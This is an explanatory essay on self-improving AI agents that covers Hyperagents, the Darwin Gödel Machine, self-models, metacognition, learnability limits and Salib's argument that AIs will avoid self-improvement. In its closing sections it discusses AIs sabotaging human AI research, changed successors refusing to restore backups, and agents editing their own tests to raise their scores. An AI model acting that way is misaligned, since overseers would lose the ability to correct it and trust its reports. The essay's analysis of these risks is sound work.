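In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let agents change how they improve themselves. In the earlier Darwin Gödel Machine, people had written the procedure that turns test results into instructions for the next edit, and the agents couldn't modify it. That procedure was designed for coding, where, unlike in poetry, an agent that gets better at its tasks also gets better at editing itself.

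A hyperagent is a single program with two parts. The task agent does the work, and the meta agent edits both the task agent and itself. Zhang and colleagues tested hyperagents on predicting whether conferences had accepted research papers, and on designing rewards for training a simulated four-legged robot. The table gives the median score on unseen tasks over five runs:

| System | Paper review | Robot rewards |
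|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents with the original meta agent making every edit | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Full hyperagent system | 0.710 | 0.372 |

The full system clearly did better than the versions with parts removed, but its lead over the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine was not statistically significant. The starting agent scored zero on paper review because its answers weren't in the required format, so some of the early improvement came from learning the format. On Polyglot, hyperagents reached 26.7%, slightly below the original Darwin Gödel Machine's 30.7%.

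Zhang and colleagues then moved hyperagents from these two tasks to a new task, which was to grade answers to olympiad-level mathematics problems. They kept each meta agent fixed and gave it 50 rounds to improve a task agent. Meta agents from the earlier runs raised the median score from 0 to 0.63, while the original meta agent did not raise it. Moving only the meta agent gave 0.62 and moving only the task agent gave 0.10, so nearly all the benefit came from better methods of improvement. But when the meta agents were editable and had 200 rounds, hyperagents from the earlier runs reached 0.64 and new ones reached 0.61, a difference that could be due to chance.

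### Reading one's own source code

An agent that can read its own source code doesn't necessarily have an embedded world model. A person can own the complete wiring diagram of her house without knowing what will happen if she cuts a particular wire.

The agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine read their own code and test results, and they presumably expect the features they propose to help. But the loop works even if these expectations are poor, because the tests remove the worst mistakes. An agent also doesn't need to know that the code is its own, since it could make the same edits if it were told that the files belonged to another agent.

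The code also leaves out the language model, which does most of the thinking. Zhang and colleagues took the best agent from the SWE-bench run, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and put other language models inside it:

| Language model | Original code | Improved code | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.0% | 50.0% | 30.0 |
| o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% | 10.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% | 40.5 |

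The same edits helped one model four times as much as another. To predict the gain, an agent would need to understand how its language model responds to the new code, which it can't learn from the code alone.

Some hyperagents came closer to having an embedded world model. One added a memory to itself and used it to record why some of its versions did better than others. It noted that version 55 was its most accurate paper reviewer but rejected too many papers, and that version 64 was better balanced. When version 66 accepted 94% of papers, the agent attributed this to an overcorrection in version 65 and planned the next version, with a target accuracy of 62% to 64%. These notes are a small causal model of how changes to the program affect its behaviour, and the agent used them to choose further changes. The model doesn't cover predictors or copies, though, so an agent could have a model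 like this without an answer to Newcomb's problem.

### The anvil problem

AIXI, the ideal learner that treats itself as separate from its environment, shows why an agent might need a self-model. In the anvil problem, a robot running an approximation of AIXI holds an anvil over its own computer. Each of its hypotheses about the world is a program that takes in the robot's actions and returns observations and rewards. None of these programs includes the computation that chooses the actions, so no hypothesis represents the possibility that the anvil will destroy that computation.

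The robot could learn to avoid some kinds of damage. It might see anvils crush other machines, or notice that its camera fails when something hits it. It might predict that its rewards would stop if it dropped the anvil, but it would still assume that it could keep choosing actions afterwards. The robot can't correct this mistake through experience, because it would have to destroy itself to find out.

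An agent like this would also misjudge improvements. Suppose an engineer offers to fit a faster processor for a fee. The agent's model leaves out the processor that chooses its actions, so the agent can't represent the benefit of choosing better ones and would see the fee as a waste of money. A Gödel machine could represent both the anvil and the faster processor, since its axioms describe its hardware.

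Partial self-models can help a great deal. *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (2026) describes a robot that Bongard, Zykov and Lipson built in 2006. It continuously inferred a model of its own body's shape and used this model to recover after damage. The robot needed a model of its body, but not of the program that controlled it.

The Darwin Gödel Machine avoids the anvil problem without any self-model. If an edit leaves an agent unable to edit code, the equivalent of an anvil falling on it, the system discards that copy and keeps the parent. This protection depends on a program outside the agent that the agent can't damage. A robot with one body, or a program that can overwrite its own backups, has no such protection.

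### The argument for metacognition

Liu and van der Schaar (2025) argue in *Position* that lasting self-improvement requires agents to manage their own learning, which they call intrinsic metacognition. An agent with this ability knows what it can and can't do, plans what to learn and how, and changes the plan when it isn't working. In most current systems, people manage the learning by choosing the tasks, the learning method and the measure of success. Liu and van der Schaar call this extrinsic metacognition.

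They expect fixed learning procedures to fail in two situations. The first is when the subject changes, since a procedure that teaches reasoning by checking answers may not work for fine motor skills. The second is when the agent's ability changes. For example, a system that learns from its own answers may become better at producing them than at judging them, and its self-assessments then stop being useful.

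STaR, a 2022 method, trains a language model on its own reasoning whenever that reasoning leads to the right answer. The model doesn't assess its abilities or choose what to practise. Voyager, a 2023 agent that plays Minecraft, keeps track of its skills and chooses its next task. It did better than versions that followed a set curriculum, including one that experts had designed. But Voyager learns every new skill the same way and never reconsiders its method.

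The hyperagent experiments support part of the argument. The original Darwin Gödel Machine failed on new subjects, while hyperagents adapted without help. This suggests that an agent that can't manage its own learning needs outside help whenever the subject changes. The experiments don't show that an agent must manage its own learning to improve, since people could fix the older system by rewriting its procedure.

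Metacognition also requires less than a full embedded world model. An agent can usefully know that it is bad at geometry while knowing nothing about its hardware or how other agents predict its choices.

### Changes that make learning harder

An agent can also make a change that looks like an improvement but damages its ability to learn. In *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) prove a result about when this can happen, using the VC dimension, a standard measure of how flexible a set of rules is. It is the largest number of examples for which the set contains a rule matching each possible combination of yes and no answers.

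For example, one set of rules gives "yes" for numbers above some cut-off and "no" for the rest, with a different cut-off for each rule. For any single number, some rules give "yes" and others give "no". But no rule gives "yes" for the smaller of two numbers and "no" for the larger, so the set's VC dimension is 1. A table that can store any answer to any question has no limit on its VC dimension.

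Learning theory guarantees that an agent with enough examples will do nearly as well on new cases as the best rule it can use, wherever the examples come from. Wang and colleagues prove that a self-modifying agent keeps this guarantee if and only if every version it could become has a VC dimension within a single finite limit.

Suppose an agent has 1,000 records of machines and wants to predict which ones will break down. It keeps replacing its rules with more flexible ones, because each change fits the records better. Eventually it can memorise all the records and score perfectly on them, but it may do no better than guessing on a new machine.

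Wang and colleagues propose that an agent should accept a change only if the new version passes two tests. Its error on separate validation data must fall by more than a set margin, and its flexibility must stay below a limit K that depends on the number of training examples, m. With high probability, every accepted change then reduces the true error. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the final error exceeds the lowest possible error within the limit by at most about

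√(K/m)

With 10,000 examples and a limit of 100, this is 0.1. With a limit of 10,000, it is 1, which guarantees nothing.

An agent that loses the guarantee could fail on some source of data, but it won't necessarily fail on the data it actually meets. The theorems in which an agent reliably destroys its ability to learn assume that its utility function rewards flexibility for its own sake. Wang and colleagues say only that, without this reward, an agent free to become more flexible could still lose the guarantee.

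Their agent also accepts any change it can prove will immediately raise its utility. Schmidhuber's machine takes future utility into account, so it could reject a change that harmed later learning, provided its axioms let it prove the harm. An agent without such foresight can follow the two-test rule, or an outside program can apply the rule for it. The agent or the program must then track how flexible the agent is, but neither needs a complete model of the agent.

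### Improvement without self-trust

An agent might avoid modelling itself by building a better optimiser outside itself. In an online exchange, one participant argued that a sufficiently intelligent optimiser must represent itself. Another replied that an agent that couldn't represent itself would still have reason to build a separate optimiser of unlimited intelligence.

The first participant answered that this only moves the self-reference. If the new optimiser serves the original agent's wishes, it has to represent the original agent, which in turn refers to the optimiser. The other participant accepted that some circularity remains, because the new optimiser is part of the world it acts on, but denied that this limits how intelligent it can be. The original agent could be dualistic and have no further role once it had passed on its goal.

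Both points seem right. An engineer can design a bridge without a theory of her own mind, and a dualistic agent could likewise design a machine without modelling itself. But the machine would be an embedded agent, so its designer would still have to choose a decision theory for it to use in evaluating its options. The second participant concluded that designing such optimisers remains an ill-posed problem until someone works out what decision theory for embedded agents should be.

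An agent can improve its abilities in many ways without designing a new mind, such as buying faster chips, running more copies of itself, or training a narrow program to do one job. None of these requires it to prove anything about how a more intelligent successor will reason. An agent worried about its copies could delete each one when its task is done and forbid copies from making further copies. Running ten copies for an hour would then give it ten hours of work, with little time for the copies' goals to change.

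*A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) gives a more abstract reason to doubt that self-modification is essential. It treats the code an agent edits as data inside a larger process. If that process has a fixed set of resources, such as language models and test results, an unchanging program with access to the same resources can simulate the process. This applies to both the Gödel machine and the Darwin Gödel Machine. Self-modification can make a system much faster, but it doesn't let the system compute anything that an unchanging program could not.

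### Why an agent might decline to improve itself

An agent that can foresee what its successor will want may decide not to build it. Salib (2024) argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that an AI, like humans, has reason to avoid creating a more capable AI because the new system might have different goals and the power to pursue them.

If an AI trained its successor on the goal that its developers specified, the successor might still learn a different goal. Suppose developers reward an AI for making paper clips, and it comes to care about bending metal into paper clip shapes. It trains a better successor with the same reward. The successor discovers that casting is more efficient than bending and comes to care about casting. The developers would get more paper clips, but the original AI would regard its successor as a failure. To prevent this, the original AI would have to find its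 own learned goals among billions of parameters and transfer them exactly, which nobody knew how to do when Salib was writing.

Salib thinks what happens depends on the order in which an AI gains three abilities: improving itself, recognising the risk of doing so, and passing its goals on to an improved version. Of the six possible orders, he finds one much more likely than the others. An AI would recognise the risk first, because this takes only a basic understanding of goals, then learn to improve itself, and finally learn to pass on its goals. He therefore predicts that progress will pause at roughly human-level ability, at least if the AIs can influence it.

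He also considers safer kinds of improvement, such as copying and faster hardware. If an AI wants to bend as much metal as possible *itself*, each copy will want the same for itself and will compete with the original. Faster hardware is less risky, but an AI that thinks thousands of times faster might develop different priorities, and humans might notice it building a chip factory. These arguments are weaker than his main one, because short-lived copies have little chance to compete and a modest increase in speed seems unlikely to change an agent's goals.

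Critics also suggested that an AI could make small changes, check each one and restore a backup if something went wrong. Salib answered that a version whose goals had changed wouldn't want to restore the old ones. This problem is serious if the new version controls the backups, but less so if a separate program does, as in the Darwin Gödel Machine. That program would still need a test that detects changes in goals as well as in ability.

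Competition could override an agent's caution, because if one AI stops improving itself and its rival doesn't, the rival gains an advantage. Salib replies that AIs may find it easier to cooperate than humans do, because they could show each other their code and there might be only a few of them. The AIs would also have to deal with humans who kept building better systems, and he suggests the AIs might sabotage that research.

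If Salib is right, a good self-model could slow self-improvement. He excludes systems without a basic model of their own goals from this prediction, since they can't recognise a reason to stop. The agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine and the hyperagent experiments don't test the prediction, because they are programmed to edit their code and never have to decide whether improving themselves would serve their goals.

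### Who completes the loop in 2026

In the self-improving systems published by late 2026, people still decided what counted as an improvement. In the main experiments in *Hyperagents*, Zhang and colleagues held fixed the underlying language models, the range of tasks, the evaluation method and the rule for choosing parents. The agents never saw the final test tasks, and people supervised every experiment. *Hyperagents* does not claim to have shown unlimited or accelerating improvement.

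Some of these limits may soon disappear. Zhang and colleagues report early results in which hyperagents also changed how the system chooses parents. The Darwin Gödel Machine's designers hope that future agents will rewrite their own training programs and produce new language models. That would take far more computing than their SWE-bench run, which took about two weeks even though the language model never changed.

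An agent that could edit its own test could raise its score by making the test easier, so the score would no longer show whether the agent had improved. The agent would need another way to judge its successors, and would then face the problem of whether to trust them, which it could avoid when the tests were set from outside.
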